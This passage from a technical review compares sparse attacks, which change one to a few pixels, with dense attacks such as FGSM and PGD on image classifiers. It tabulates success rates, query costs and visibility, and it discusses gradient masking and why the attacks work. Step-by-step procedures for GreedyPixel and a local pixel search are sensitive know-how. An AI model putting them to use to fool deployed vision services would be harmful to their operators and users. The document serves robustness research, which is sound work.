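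They then make the limit depend on the surrounding image. For each colour value, they compute one standard deviation over the value and its two horizontal neighbours, and another over the value and its two vertical neighbours. The local limit σ is the square root of the smaller one. The attack can change the value to anything between (1 − κσ) and (1 + κσ) times the original, where κ is a constant the attacker chooses.

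Along a straight vertical edge, for example, the colours differ from left to right but not from top to bottom, so the smaller standard deviation is zero and the attack can't change these pixels. In a textured area with σ = 0.25 and κ = 0.4, a value of 0.60 may vary from 0.54 to 0.66. Each pixel also has one multiplier for all three colours, so it mostly becomes lighter or darker.

These restrictions make the attack much less successful. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a version of PGD with κ = 0.4 and a budget of 100 pixels reduced accuracy to 27.6%, a success rate of about 69%. Without the colour limits, CornerSearch had succeeded on 98% of images with a tenth as many pixels. The version of CornerSearch with colour limits succeeded on about 41%, but it usually changed only a few of the permitted pixels.

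GreedyPixel, the attack by Wang and colleagues, can work with an l-infinity budget ε. It processes the pixels one at a time:

1. Compute gradients on a surrogate, a different network that the attacker controls, and sort the pixels by the total size of their gradient entries.
2. For the next pixel on the list, query the target network on all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colours.
3. Keep the best combination if it lowers the margin, and otherwise leave the pixel unchanged.
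4. Continue down the list until the prediction changes or the queries run out.

GreedyPixel and CornerSearch both use 8,192 queries for one pass over a CIFAR-10 image. But GreedyPixel keeps each useful change before it tests the next pixel, so it tests each pixel with the earlier changes in place.

After one full pass, changing a single pixel may still improve the attack, because later changes can alter the best choice for an earlier pixel. Wang and colleagues state that no such improvement is possible after one pass, but this is guaranteed only after a full pass in which the attack changes nothing.

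Restricting GreedyPixel to the pixels at the top of its list shows how many small changes it needs. The target was an undefended WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with an ε of 4/255:

| Share of pixels available | Number of pixels | Success, surrogate gradients | Success, target's own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 102 | 29.9% | 50.3% |
| 30% | 307 | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| 50% | 512 | 97.6% | 98.6% |
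| 100% | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

BruSLe reached about the same success rate on this network by changing ten pixels as GreedyPixel did by changing 512. But GreedyPixel's 512 small changes have an l2 norm of at most 0.61, while turning ten pixels from black to white gives a norm of 5.5. An attacker can reduce either the number of changed pixels or the l2 norm of the perturbation, at the expense of the other.

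On ImageNet, GreedyPixel's success rate depended heavily on how well it ranked the pixels. With 20,000 queries and an ε of 4/255, it succeeded against ResNet-50 on 54.9% of images when it took the pixels in random order. Ranking them by a surrogate's gradients raised this only to 60.0%, while ranking them by the target's own gradients raised it to 86.1%. With 400,000 queries, almost enough for a full pass, the attack reached 99.9% using the surrogate's gradients.

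Without the colour limit, GreedyPixel succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.9% of ImageNet images for ResNet-50. But its average query counts imply that it visited about 40 and 120 pixels, respectively, compared with BruSLe's 10 and 50. Its higher success rates therefore don't show that it makes better use of a fixed pixel budget.

Wang and colleagues asked 30 people which altered images they couldn't tell from the originals. On CIFAR-10, they couldn't distinguish 47 of 50 GreedyPixel images made with the 4/255 limit, 4 of 50 made without it, and none of the 50 BruSLe images. On ImageNet, the counts were 49 with the limit, 20 without it, and 2 for BruSLe. Changing only a few pixels was not enough to make the changes invisible, even on ImageNet's larger photographs.

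### Changing pixels in groups

Group-sparse attacks tend to change pixels that lie close together, whereas the attacks above may scatter their changes anywhere. Researchers use group-sparse attacks partly to find the regions that matter to a classifier, since scattered pixels are hard to interpret. Heshmati and colleagues trace the approach to StrAttack, which slides a window over the image and limits the number of windows that contain changes.

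ATOS builds this preference into its smooth count by using overlapping groups. Suppose each group contains two neighbouring pixels in a row, and each pixel belongs to two groups. Changing pixels 2 and 3 affects three groups (1–2, 2–3 and 3–4), while changing pixels 2 and 4 affects four. The penalty is therefore lower for neighbouring pixels, but the attacker doesn't have to fix the region's position or shape beforehand. A group can also consist of one pixel's three colour values, so that the attack counts pixels instead of values.

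Heshmati and colleagues report a 100% success rate for ATOS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attack has no fixed limit on the number of pixels it can change, so this figure isn't directly comparable to a success rate at 10 or 50 pixels.

An attack is harder when all the changed pixels must be in one place. Croce and colleagues adapted Sparse-RS to search for the position and contents of a square patch of 20 by 20 pixels. The patch attack succeeded on 87.8% of ImageNet images for VGG-16 and 79.5% for ResNet-50. With the same limit of 10,000 queries, changing 50 scattered pixels succeeded more often on both networks, although the patch contains eight times as many pixels.

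### Norms between l1 and l2

An attacker can also make a perturbation more or less sparse by changing the norm that limits it. For a single gradient step with an lp budget, where p is greater than 1, the best change to each colour value is proportional to

|gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

as long as no value reaches the end of the colour range. Take two gradient entries of 0.4 and 0.3. At p = 2, the first value changes 1.3 times as much as the second. The ratio is 1.8 at p = 1.5, 2.6 at p = 1.3 and 18 at p = 1.1. The closer p gets to 1, the more of the change falls on the largest gradient entries.

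In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested whether complete attacks follow this pattern. They used nine networks, including vision transformers, on four datasets. For each value of p from 1 to 2, they set the budget so that the attack reduced accuracy to a third of its original level.

They measured how unevenly the change was distributed instead of counting nonzero values. One of their measures, the Hoyer measure, is 1 if the whole change falls on one colour value and 0 if all the values change equally. Changing ten CIFAR-10 pixels from black to white would score 0.92, and changing half of all the colour values equally would score 0.30.

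Sparsity generally fell as p rose towards 2, but it peaked near p = 1.3 instead of at p = 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to the change from a version of Auto-PGD at p = 1 to Auto-Frank-Wolfe at every higher value. The switch could explain a jump between p = 1 and p = 1.01, but not the drop in sparsity as p decreased from 1.3 to 1.01, because the same algorithm produced all those results.

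The paper also contradicts itself about which algorithm produces sparser perturbations. It names Auto-PGD at p = 1 in one passage and Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01 in two others. The l0 counts support the second claim for most networks.

The best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations was at about p = 1.3 for convolutional networks and often between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers. Even with p close to 1, the attacks on the ViT networks altered a large share of the pixels, so an l1 budget doesn't guarantee that an attack changes only a few pixels.

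## How do the two kinds of attack compare on the same classifier?

Su and colleagues compared their one-pixel attack with FGSM and with a local search that changes about 30 pixels. The published rates and confidence below come from their table for clean CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives the rates recalculated for only the images the networks classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Network | Pixels changed | Published rate | Confidence | Success on correctly classified images |
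|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel | Network in Network | 1 | 35.20% | 60.08% | 35.2% |
| One-pixel | VGG | 1 | 31.40% | 53.58% | 31.4% |
| Local search | Network in Network | 33 | 97.89% | 72% | 97.5% |
| Local search | VGG | 30 | 97.98% | 77% | 97.5% |
| FGSM | Network in Network | 1,024 | 93.67% | 93% | 92.4% |
| FGSM | VGG | 1,024 | 90.93% | 90% | 88.7% |

Su and colleagues copied the local search and FGSM rows from *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016), and every figure matches. They credit the FGSM rows to the paper that introduced FGSM, but the experiments in that paper used other networks. The table therefore compares attacks on separately trained networks that share only a type of architecture.

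The published rates are also based on different sets of images. Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, while Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reported the error rate on the whole test set, including the 16.54% and 19.79% of images that their networks misclassified without an attack. Correcting for this lowers the rates by at most about two points, so it barely affects the comparison.

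Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ran FGSM with an epsilon of 0.2 on normalised images. If they scaled each colour to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, this would be about 13/255 on the original pixel scale, well above the usual 8/255. They chose 0.2 because it was the smallest value at which FGSM became competitive with their own attack. At 0.1, FGSM produced around 10% fewer adversarial images on Network in Network.

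In the table, one pixel is enough for about a third of the images, although Su and colleagues conclude in the caption that it is enough for "most of the natural images". The table does support the weaker claim that changing 30 pixels can work about as well as changing all 1,024 slightly.

### A local search over about 30 pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search needs only the network's outputs. It works as follows:

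1. Choose 10% of the pixels at random.
2. Change each of them strongly, one at a time, and query the network on each altered image.
3. Select the five pixels whose changes most reduce the probability of the true class, and multiply their colour values by 1.5. If a value leaves the valid range, wrap it around to the other end.
4. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the pixels in a small square around each of the five.

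On a scale from −1 to 1, a bright value of 0.8 would become 1.2 and wrap around to −0.8, which is dark. The search runs for up to 150 rounds, so it can change at most 750 pixels. The first round takes about 100 queries on a CIFAR-10 image, and each later round takes at most about 500. Changing 33 pixels takes seven rounds and at most about 3,100 queries, which is a quarter of the lowest average that Su and colleagues report for the one-pixel attack.

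Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also tested changing single random pixels to colours that could lie far outside the valid range. At the most extreme setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried on CIFAR-10 images changed the prediction. The one-pixel attack's modest success rate therefore depends on the limited colour range as well as the pixel count.

Image size can reverse the ranking. On STL-10, which has 96 by 96 colour images, the local search succeeded on about 27% of correctly classified images for Network in Network and 28% for VGG, while FGSM succeeded on 80% and 85%. The local search could change at most 750 pixels, which is 73% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 8% of an STL-10 image.

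### Norm, access and search method

PGD and the one-pixel attack differ in the norm that limits the perturbation, the attacker's access to the network, and the search method, so comparing them varies all three at once. The two norms and two levels of access can be combined in four ways, each of which allows different search methods.

The most complete set of published figures is for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The figures for Auto-PGD, GreedyPixel, GFCS and BruSLe come from Wang and colleagues, and the other two come from the 2020 Sparse-RS experiments. The two groups used different images and may have used differently trained copies of ResNet-50.

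| | With gradients | By queries |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, up to 4/255 per colour value | Auto-PGD: 99.9% | GreedyPixel: 60.0%; GFCS: 42.2%; Square Attack: not tested |
| Sparse, up to 50 pixels | PGD0: 76%; Sparse-PGD and sigma-zero: not tested | BruSLe: 98.0%; Sparse-RS: 95% |

Without direct access to gradients, the best dense result drops by 40 points, while the best sparse result rises by 22. The dense drop would be even larger without the surrogate networks that guide GreedyPixel and GFCS. Comparing only Auto-PGD with BruSLe would miss this difference and suggest that the two kinds of attack are about equally strong.

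The dense query figure reflects how GreedyPixel works more than how dense attacks perform in general. With 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel can reach only 2,500 of the image's 50,176 pixels. Square Attack would probably do better because it changes many pixels per query. It picks a square at random, shifts each colour throughout the square up or down by epsilon, and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error.

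On CIFAR-10, these differences almost disappear. Against a WideResNet-28-10, Auto-PGD succeeded on 100% of images, and BruSLe succeeded on 98.7% with ten pixels. MCG, a dense attack that trains a perturbation generator in advance, succeeded on 99.5% with an average of 745 queries. These rates are too close to 100% to rank the methods.

In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) ran the same search methods on the same CIFAR-10 networks under two kinds of limit. One allowed changes to 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels. The other allowed every colour value to change by up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 levels out of 255. The table shows how many of 100 images each method succeeded on against a ResNet.

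| Search method | What the budget limits | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | Pixels | 24 | 70 | 75 | 79 |
| Differential evolution | Levels per colour value | 5 | 23 | 53 | 82 |
| CMA-ES | Pixels | 12 | 52 | 73 | 85 |
| CMA-ES | Levels per colour value | 33 | 71 | 76 | 83 |

Changing one pixel works much better than changing every value by one level when the attack uses differential evolution, but the opposite is true with CMA-ES. Differential evolution works well on the five numbers that describe a one-pixel change, but poorly on the 3,072 that describe a dense one. Researchers who use only one of these methods could draw the wrong conclusion about which norm leaves the network more exposed.

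A one-pixel budget also isn't equivalent to a one-level budget. On another set of images, the successful one-level changes to the ResNet's inputs had an average l2 norm of about 0.15, compared with 0.75 for the one-pixel changes. Kotyan and Vargas put the one-level change at about 12% of the one-pixel change, but the l2 norms in their table give 20% to 23%, depending on the network.

### Do the same images fall to both attacks?

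Kotyan and Vargas also checked which images each attack succeeded on. With CMA-ES and a budget of 10, the sparse attack succeeded on 85 of the 100 ResNet images and the dense attack on 83. About 17 images were vulnerable to only one of the attacks. These figures imply that about 75 were vulnerable to both and about 8 to neither.

If the two attacks had succeeded independently, only one of them would have worked on about 27 images. An image that is vulnerable to one attack is therefore more likely to be vulnerable to the other, though the overlap is far from complete. For some of the 17 images on which only one attack succeeded, a longer search might have found the missing perturbation. Most images are vulnerable to both attacks at a budget this large, so the result may not hold for single pixels.

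### Cost and transfer

Counting both forward and backward passes, the one-pixel attack takes on average 310 to 640 times as many passes through a network as a 20-step PGD run. BruSLe needed only 367 queries on average against the WideResNet, about nine times as many passes as PGD. The networks differ, but many of the one-pixel attack's extra passes seem to result from its tight pixel limit and search method rather than its lack of gradients.

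Running times depend on the software and on how many queries run in parallel. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan measured 0.58 seconds for their local search and 0.02 seconds for FGSM on the same Network in Network model. Wang and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds for BruSLe and 1.7 seconds for Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet with ResNet-50, BruSLe took 7.2 seconds and Auto-PGD took 2.5 seconds.

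An attacker who has no gradients and can make only a few queries has to rely on transfer. Of the images the local search made against one Network in Network, 25% to 43% also fooled versions with different filter sizes, numbers of layers or learning rates. In the 2017 experiments, PGD images transferred much better between two CIFAR-10 ResNets, but those networks had the same design and the perturbation budget was 8/255.

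Kotyan and Vargas tested the transfer of both kinds of attack on the same set of networks. Sparse examples fooled other networks less often than most dense ones did. They explain this by arguing that the best pixel positions are more specific to a network than small changes across the whole image are. They didn't hold perturbation size constant, so it could also explain part of the result.

Dense perturbations don't always transfer well either. With a budget of 4/255, three transfer attacks that Wang and colleagues tested succeeded on only 8.0% to 19.5% of images against ResNet-50 and 3.8% to 9.0% against a vision transformer. The surrogate was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that differs considerably from both target models.

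### Visibility

In Wang and colleagues' viewer study, 32 of 50 AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10 and 38 of 50 on ImageNet looked the same as the originals, compared with 0 and 2 for BruSLe. AutoAttack's dense changes of up to 4/255 were therefore much harder to see than BruSLe's 10 or 50 recoloured pixels. The viewers didn't judge single-pixel changes or dense changes at 8/255.

Automatic similarity measures don't always match the viewers' judgments. The table gives the results for AutoAttack and BruSLe on the WideResNet and ResNet-50. SSIM, the structural similarity score, is higher for images that are more alike. LPIPS compares images using the internal features of a trained network, and a lower value means they are more alike.

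| Images | Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | Looked unchanged to viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.982 | 0.0006 | 32 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | BruSLe | 0.876 | 0.0168 | 0 of 50 |
| ImageNet | AutoAttack | 0.955 | 0.0343 | 38 of 50 |
| ImageNet | BruSLe | 0.977 | 0.0616 | 2 of 50 |

BruSLe's ImageNet pictures are closer to the originals by SSIM than AutoAttack's are, although viewers noticed the changes in nearly all of BruSLe's. SSIM averages over the whole picture, so 50 conspicuous pixels out of 50,176 hardly lower the score. LPIPS ranks the attacks in the same order as the viewers on both datasets.

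### Resizing and compression

None of these comparisons measures how many adversarial images still work after resizing or compression. Su and colleagues avoided both effects by resizing their ImageNet photographs before the attack and converting them from JPEG to PNG, which stores every pixel exactly. If an attacker uploads the image as a JPEG, compression can change the pixels the attack altered.

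Halving an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels would reduce a one-pixel change to a quarter of its strength. A dense change, such as one made by FGSM or PGD, would survive where neighbouring values moved in the same direction and cancel where they moved in opposite directions. Resizing could therefore weaken either kind of attack, and which it weakened more would depend on the pattern of the change and the resizing method.

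Some evidence suggests that both kinds of attack can work outside a controlled test. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan cite a 2016 experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after passing through a camera. Wang and colleagues attacked Google's and Amazon's image services with at most 400 queries, changing fewer than 50 pixels per image. The services' confidence in the correct class fell, sometimes to zero. The published examples don't give a success rate, so they can't show which kind of attack works better in these conditions.

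### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can make a network look robust when it is easy to fool, because the network's gradients are zero or noisy, or point in the wrong direction.

One sign of gradient masking is that FGSM succeeds more often than PGD under the same budget. PGD can reach every image that FGSM can, so extra steps should help if the gradients are useful and the settings are sensible. Another sign is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one under the same budget. The white-box attacker has the same information plus the gradients, so it should do at least as well.

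Both signs can also result from a badly configured attack, which probably explains why PGD had almost no effect in the vision transformer test described earlier.

In Kotyan and Vargas's results, a black-box attack clearly beat a white-box one. On the ResNet, PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 55% of images, barely more than FGSM's 52%. Their dense black-box search succeeded on 77% with a budget of only 5/255. PGD's larger budget allowed every perturbation the search found, so PGD missed a successful perturbation on at least 22% of the images. The black-box search did better on six of the seven networks. The journal version, *Adversarial robustness assessment* (2022), confirms that PGD took 20 steps of 2/255, which should have been enough.

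Changing every colour value by 8 levels gives an l2 norm of about 1.74, but PGD's average on the ResNet was only 0.65. One possible explanation is that the network was so confident that the gradient was exactly zero for many images, but Kotyan and Vargas did not test this. There may also have been a fault in the set-up, since PGD normally succeeds on nearly every image against an undefended network like this ResNet.

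A sparse query attack can reveal a similar problem because it doesn't rely on gradients. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan trained each CIFAR-10 network with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers. The table shows their results converted to success rates on correctly classified images.

| Network | Batch normalisation | FGSM | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
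| Network in Network | No | 92.4% | 97.5% |
| Network in Network | Yes | 66.8% | 97.3% |
| VGG | No | 88.7% | 97.5% |
| VGG | Yes | 0% | 97.2% |

Su and colleagues copied the rows for networks without batch normalisation. With batch normalisation, FGSM produced no adversarial images on VGG, although the local search still succeeded almost every time. The local search results don't support Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's suggestion that batch normalisation makes networks somewhat more resilient. Gradient masking or an error in computing the gradients is a more likely explanation for FGSM's failure. ResNets normally use batch normalisation too, and FGSM succeeded on about 70% of images against the ResNet tested in 2017.

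The local search can't prove that FGSM's gradients were masked, because it changes 30 pixels by more than FGSM's budget allows. A network could resist all small dense changes and still be vulnerable to a few large ones. Square Attack with FGSM's epsilon or dense adversarial examples transferred from another network would test for masking more directly. If either succeeded, FGSM must have missed perturbations within its budget.

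A failed one-pixel attack is weak evidence of robustness, since most attempts on clean CIFAR-10 images fail even on undefended networks. The search can also miss pixels that work. On the ResNet, differential evolution found a working pixel for 24 of 100 images and CMA-ES for only 12, so CMA-ES missed one in at least 12 images. A network that resists one-pixel attacks may still be vulnerable to dense attacks. On a WideResNet, CMA-ES succeeded on 11 images with one pixel and on 97 with a dense change of at most three levels.

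### What a fair comparison must report

Morshed and colleagues recommend that one-pixel studies report the success rate, the queries or running time, the similarity to the original image and the change in confidence. A comparison with dense attacks needs more detail:

- Both attacks should target the same trained network, since batch normalisation alone changed FGSM's success on VGG from 89% to zero.
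- The success rate should count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.
- Each budget needs its norm and its scale. An epsilon of 0.2 means little without the normalisation, and an l0 budget may count pixels or colour values.
- The cost should include the queries or gradient steps spent on failed attacks, as well as the search method and its limit.

Giving both attacks the same l2 budget doesn't necessarily make them comparable, because one change may preserve what the image shows while the other doesn't. Kotyan and Vargas constructed an unrecognisable picture with an l2 distance of only 1.40 from the original, which is less than the 1.73 produced by turning one black pixel white.

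A better approach is to report success at several budgets for each kind of attack. The table gives Kotyan and Vargas's CMA-ES results on 100 images for three networks. CapsNet is a capsule network, which passes information between groups of units rather than between single units.

| Network | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 10 pixels | 1 level | 3 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 11 | 55 | 94 | 15 | 97 | 100 |
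| DenseNet | 9 | 43 | 78 | 23 | 68 | 74 |
| CapsNet | 21 | 37 | 57 | 13 | 34 | 97 |

CapsNet is the easiest of the three to fool with one pixel but the hardest with ten, so a sparse-attack test at a single budget could rank it as either the least or the most robust. Under dense attacks, it is the hardest to fool with a budget of three levels but does much worse than DenseNet with a budget of ten.

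## Why can both kinds of change alter the prediction?

PGD at the usual budget fools an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on almost every image, while changing the colour of one pixel fools it on roughly a quarter to a third. Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples, most of them to account for dense attacks. The best known is the linear explanation, which can also be used to calculate how much one pixel can contribute.

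### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with the linear classifier, whose score FGSM shifts by ε‖w‖₁. They write this shift as

ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The l-infinity norm of this perturbation is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score grows with n. On an MNIST image, with 784 inputs and an ε of 0.25, the score changes by 196m. Switching 196 pixels of average weight between black and white would have the same effect.

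In their logistic regression test, this raised the error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation was the pattern of the weights' signs, and a person could not readily tell that it was related to 3s and 7s.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly, which makes the networks easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for instance, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's class scores for one MNIST digit as they increased ε in the FGSM direction. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the network misclassified the digit over a wide, continuous range of ε.

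The linear explanation also accounts for transfer. If networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation that fools one should make the others give the same wrong answer. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified a digit altered to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was only 54.3% for a radial basis function network, a much less linear model whose units respond only to images near a particular point. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that linear behaviour is a major cause of shared mistakes, but not the only one.

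Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016 that the explanation makes two false predictions. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) identifies these as the predictions that every linear classifier has adversarial examples and that the problem gets worse with more inputs. Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier without adversarial examples and found that the effect did not increase with the number of inputs.

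More inputs need not help a dense attack. Suppose someone doubles an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four. A linear classifier can give the same score as before if each copy has a quarter of the original weight. The number of inputs n is four times as large and the average weight m is a quarter as large, so the dense attack's effect on the score, ε · m · n, is unchanged. But recolouring one pixel has only a quarter of its original effect. By this reasoning, larger images should resist one-pixel attacks better, but not dense ones.

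### The most that one pixel can gain

For a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of the weights. Write g_jc for its entry at pixel j and colour channel c, and x_jc for the colour value there, between 0 and 1. FGSM's first-order gain in the loss, ignoring clipping, is

ε · Σⱼ Σ_c |g_jc|

An attacker who may change only pixel j can move each of its three values as far as the colour range allows. If g_jc is positive, the best choice is to raise the value to 1, a distance of 1 − x_jc. If it is negative, the best choice is to lower the value to 0, a distance of x_jc. With r_jc for whichever of these distances applies, the best single pixel gains

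maxⱼ Σ_c |g_jc| · r_jc

Dense attacks add up the sensitivities of all the pixels and multiply the total by a small number. A one-pixel attack uses only the largest sensitivity, but multiplies it by up to 1.

Suppose all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image have the same magnitude m. A dense change of 8/255 raises the loss by 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 96m, while changing one pixel raises it by at most 3m. In the earlier example, with m = 0.01 and a probability of 0.90 for the true class, the dense change cut that probability to about 0.34, while the best single-pixel change would cut it only to 0.87.

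To match the dense change, the pixel's gradient entries would have to be about 33 times as large as the others. The factor is slightly more than 96 ÷ 3 because making one pixel more sensitive also helps the dense attack. The required factor falls quickly if the attacker may change more pixels:

| Pixels changed, with full room to move | Gain if all entries equal m | Sensitivity needed to match the dense change |
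|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3m | 33 times the other pixels' |
| 3 | 9m | 11 times |
| 10 | 30m | 3.3 times |
| 33 | 99m | About the same |

Few pixels can change by the full range. A mid-grey pixel can move each value by only 0.5, so its entries would need to be about 68 times as large as the others. Still, the table broadly fits the experiments, in which one pixel is usually too few and ten well-chosen pixels are nearly always enough on an undefended network.

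The calculation uses the gradient at the original image, which is much less reliable for predicting the effect of the one-pixel attack because that attack's changes can be 32 times as large as 8/255. Take a ReLU unit that outputs max(0, 4x − 2) for a single colour value x. At x = 0.30, the output and gradient are both zero. A dense change of 8/255 raises x to 0.33, and the output stays at zero. Raising x to 1 gives an output of 2. The one-pixel attack can therefore exploit units whose gradient is zero at the original image, and its success depends both on how concentrated the sensitivity is and on how the network responds to large local changes.

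### Is accumulation unnecessary?

Su and colleagues argue that their attack casts doubt on the linear explanation. They could change the prediction by altering one pixel, so they write that the accumulation of many small changes "might not be necessary" to explain why images are sensitive to small perturbations.

The one-pixel attack failed on between 65% and 77% of the clean CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly, so accumulation over many pixels may still be needed for most images. On the Kaggle images, it changed each colour value of the attacked pixel by an average of 15 to 18 times the limit usually set for FGSM and PGD. It therefore doesn't create the situation that Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to explain, in which a network fails although no single input changes much.

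A linear classifier with one very large weight would be easy to fool by changing a single pixel, without adding up the effects of changes to many pixels. The success of a one-pixel attack is therefore not evidence against linearity itself.

Small effects may also add up inside the network when only one pixel changes. A convolutional layer slides each filter across the image, so a pixel away from the border contributes to many outputs. In the versions that Su and colleagues trained, such a pixel contributes to 576 outputs of the first layer in VGG16 (nine positions of 64 filters), 864 in AllConv and 4,800 in Network in Network. Su and colleagues didn't test whether the misclassifications came from a few strongly affected units or many weakly affected ones.

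### Bends on the way to an adversarial example

A network built from ReLU units is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and its slope can change where two regions meet. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method for finding every slope change along a straight line between two images. They applied it to the line from a test image to its FGSM version, choosing cases where the prediction had changed.

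In one study, the straight line from an image to its FGSM-perturbed version usually crossed many of the network's linear regions, so the network was not linear around the image. The line also usually crossed more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction, so the network was typically less linear in the FGSM direction. For ordinarily trained networks on one dataset, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76.

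Because many slight bends would matter little, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They conclude that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

That is a strong argument against using the gradient to predict exactly how much the scores will change, but weaker evidence against the idea that small changes add up. The 250% figure compares whole gradients, while FGSM's effect depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the FGSM step. That part can keep its sign even when the rest changes a lot, and the FGSM step did change the prediction in every case examined.

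PGD's advantage over FGSM supports the same conclusion. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that the linear explanation does not easily account for this advantage, since a single step would be enough if the loss were linear. On the ResNet tested in 2017, the gradient at the original image was enough for most of the successful attacks, but the rest needed PGD's updated gradients.

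Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions over the same distance. This fits poorly with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A perfectly linear classifier can be hard to attack if its score is large compared with ε‖w‖₁, the most a dense perturbation can change it. A classifier is vulnerable when its total sensitivity is high relative to its margin, which can be true of either a linear or a curved function.

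### How one pixel's influence spreads

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, followed the effect of a single changed pixel through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of outputs with one value per position. For every layer, Vargas and Su subtracted the altered image's feature maps from the original's and took the largest difference across the filters at each position, which gave what they call a propagation map. A second version averages the differences instead.

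In a successful one-pixel attack, the changed pixel's influence began as a small spot and spread in deeper layers. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, with differences close to the largest values the original image had produced there. The average difference stayed about the same from layer to layer and came mostly from a few filters.

The maps of failed attacks often look much the same. Vargas and Su moved the changed pixel to positions where it no longer altered the prediction and give three examples:

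- For a picture of a cat, the influence faded until it was almost invisible in the last layer.
- For a picture of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%.
- For a picture of an airplane, it also spread strongly, but the confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

The average difference at each layer was very similar for the 318 successful attacks and the 682 failed ones. The pixels changed in the successful attacks tended to lie closer to the centre of the image, which isn't surprising, since the object is usually there.

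The airplane example shows that a large disturbance in the last layer isn't enough to change the prediction. The disturbance also has to favour another class. The maps record how much the outputs differ, but not which class the difference favours. They therefore show how a local change can reach the whole network, but can't be used to tell which changes will alter the prediction.

The printed formula also omits the absolute value when it subtracts the altered output from the original, although the abstract refers to absolute differences. If the maps follow the formula, a position where every filter's output rose would not stand out.

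### Moving the change to a neighbouring pixel

Vargas and Su also tested how much the exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and changing one pixel altered the prediction for 1,638 of them on a ResNet and 2,934 on LeNet. For each success, they applied the same change to a random one of the eight adjacent pixels and, separately, to a random pixel anywhere in the image.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
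|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change, adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change, random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The second and third rows count only images on which the original attack had succeeded. On LeNet, moving the change by one pixel worked about seven times as often as moving it to a random position, and on the ResNet it worked ten times as often. Effective pixels therefore tend to lie close together, which should help a search method such as differential evolution. A rate of 3.1% at random positions also means the same change would work, on average, at about 32 of the 1,024 pixels in an image that can be attacked.

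Vargas and Su infer that the weak parts of a network are receptive fields, rather than pixels or individual units. A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence its output. They argue that changing any pixel in this region affects the whole convolution, so neighbouring pixels should be about equally vulnerable. They see further support in the similar rates for the two networks, even though the original attack succeeded much more often on LeNet.

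The inference is plausible but goes beyond the experiment. A filter has a different weight for each position in its window, so the same change at a neighbouring pixel doesn't produce the same output from a given unit. A better reason to expect some success is that shifting a convolutional layer's input shifts its output, and a one-pixel shift may barely affect later layers that combine nearby outputs. Even so, the moved change failed about two times in three, so its exact position usually matters.

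Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar colours and belong to the same part of the object, which could produce the same result in a network without local receptive fields. Tests on two convolutional networks can't distinguish between these explanations. It would be more informative to move the change by two, three or more pixels, and to repeat the test on a network that isn't convolutional.

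### Distance to the decision boundary

An adversarial perturbation must move the image across the decision boundary, where the network's two highest class scores are equal. For a linear classifier with weights w and score s, the image's distance from the boundary is s / ‖w‖₂ in the l2 norm and s / ‖w‖₁ in the l-infinity norm. A one-pixel attacker must cross the boundary by changing just one of the image's 1,024 pixels to another valid colour.

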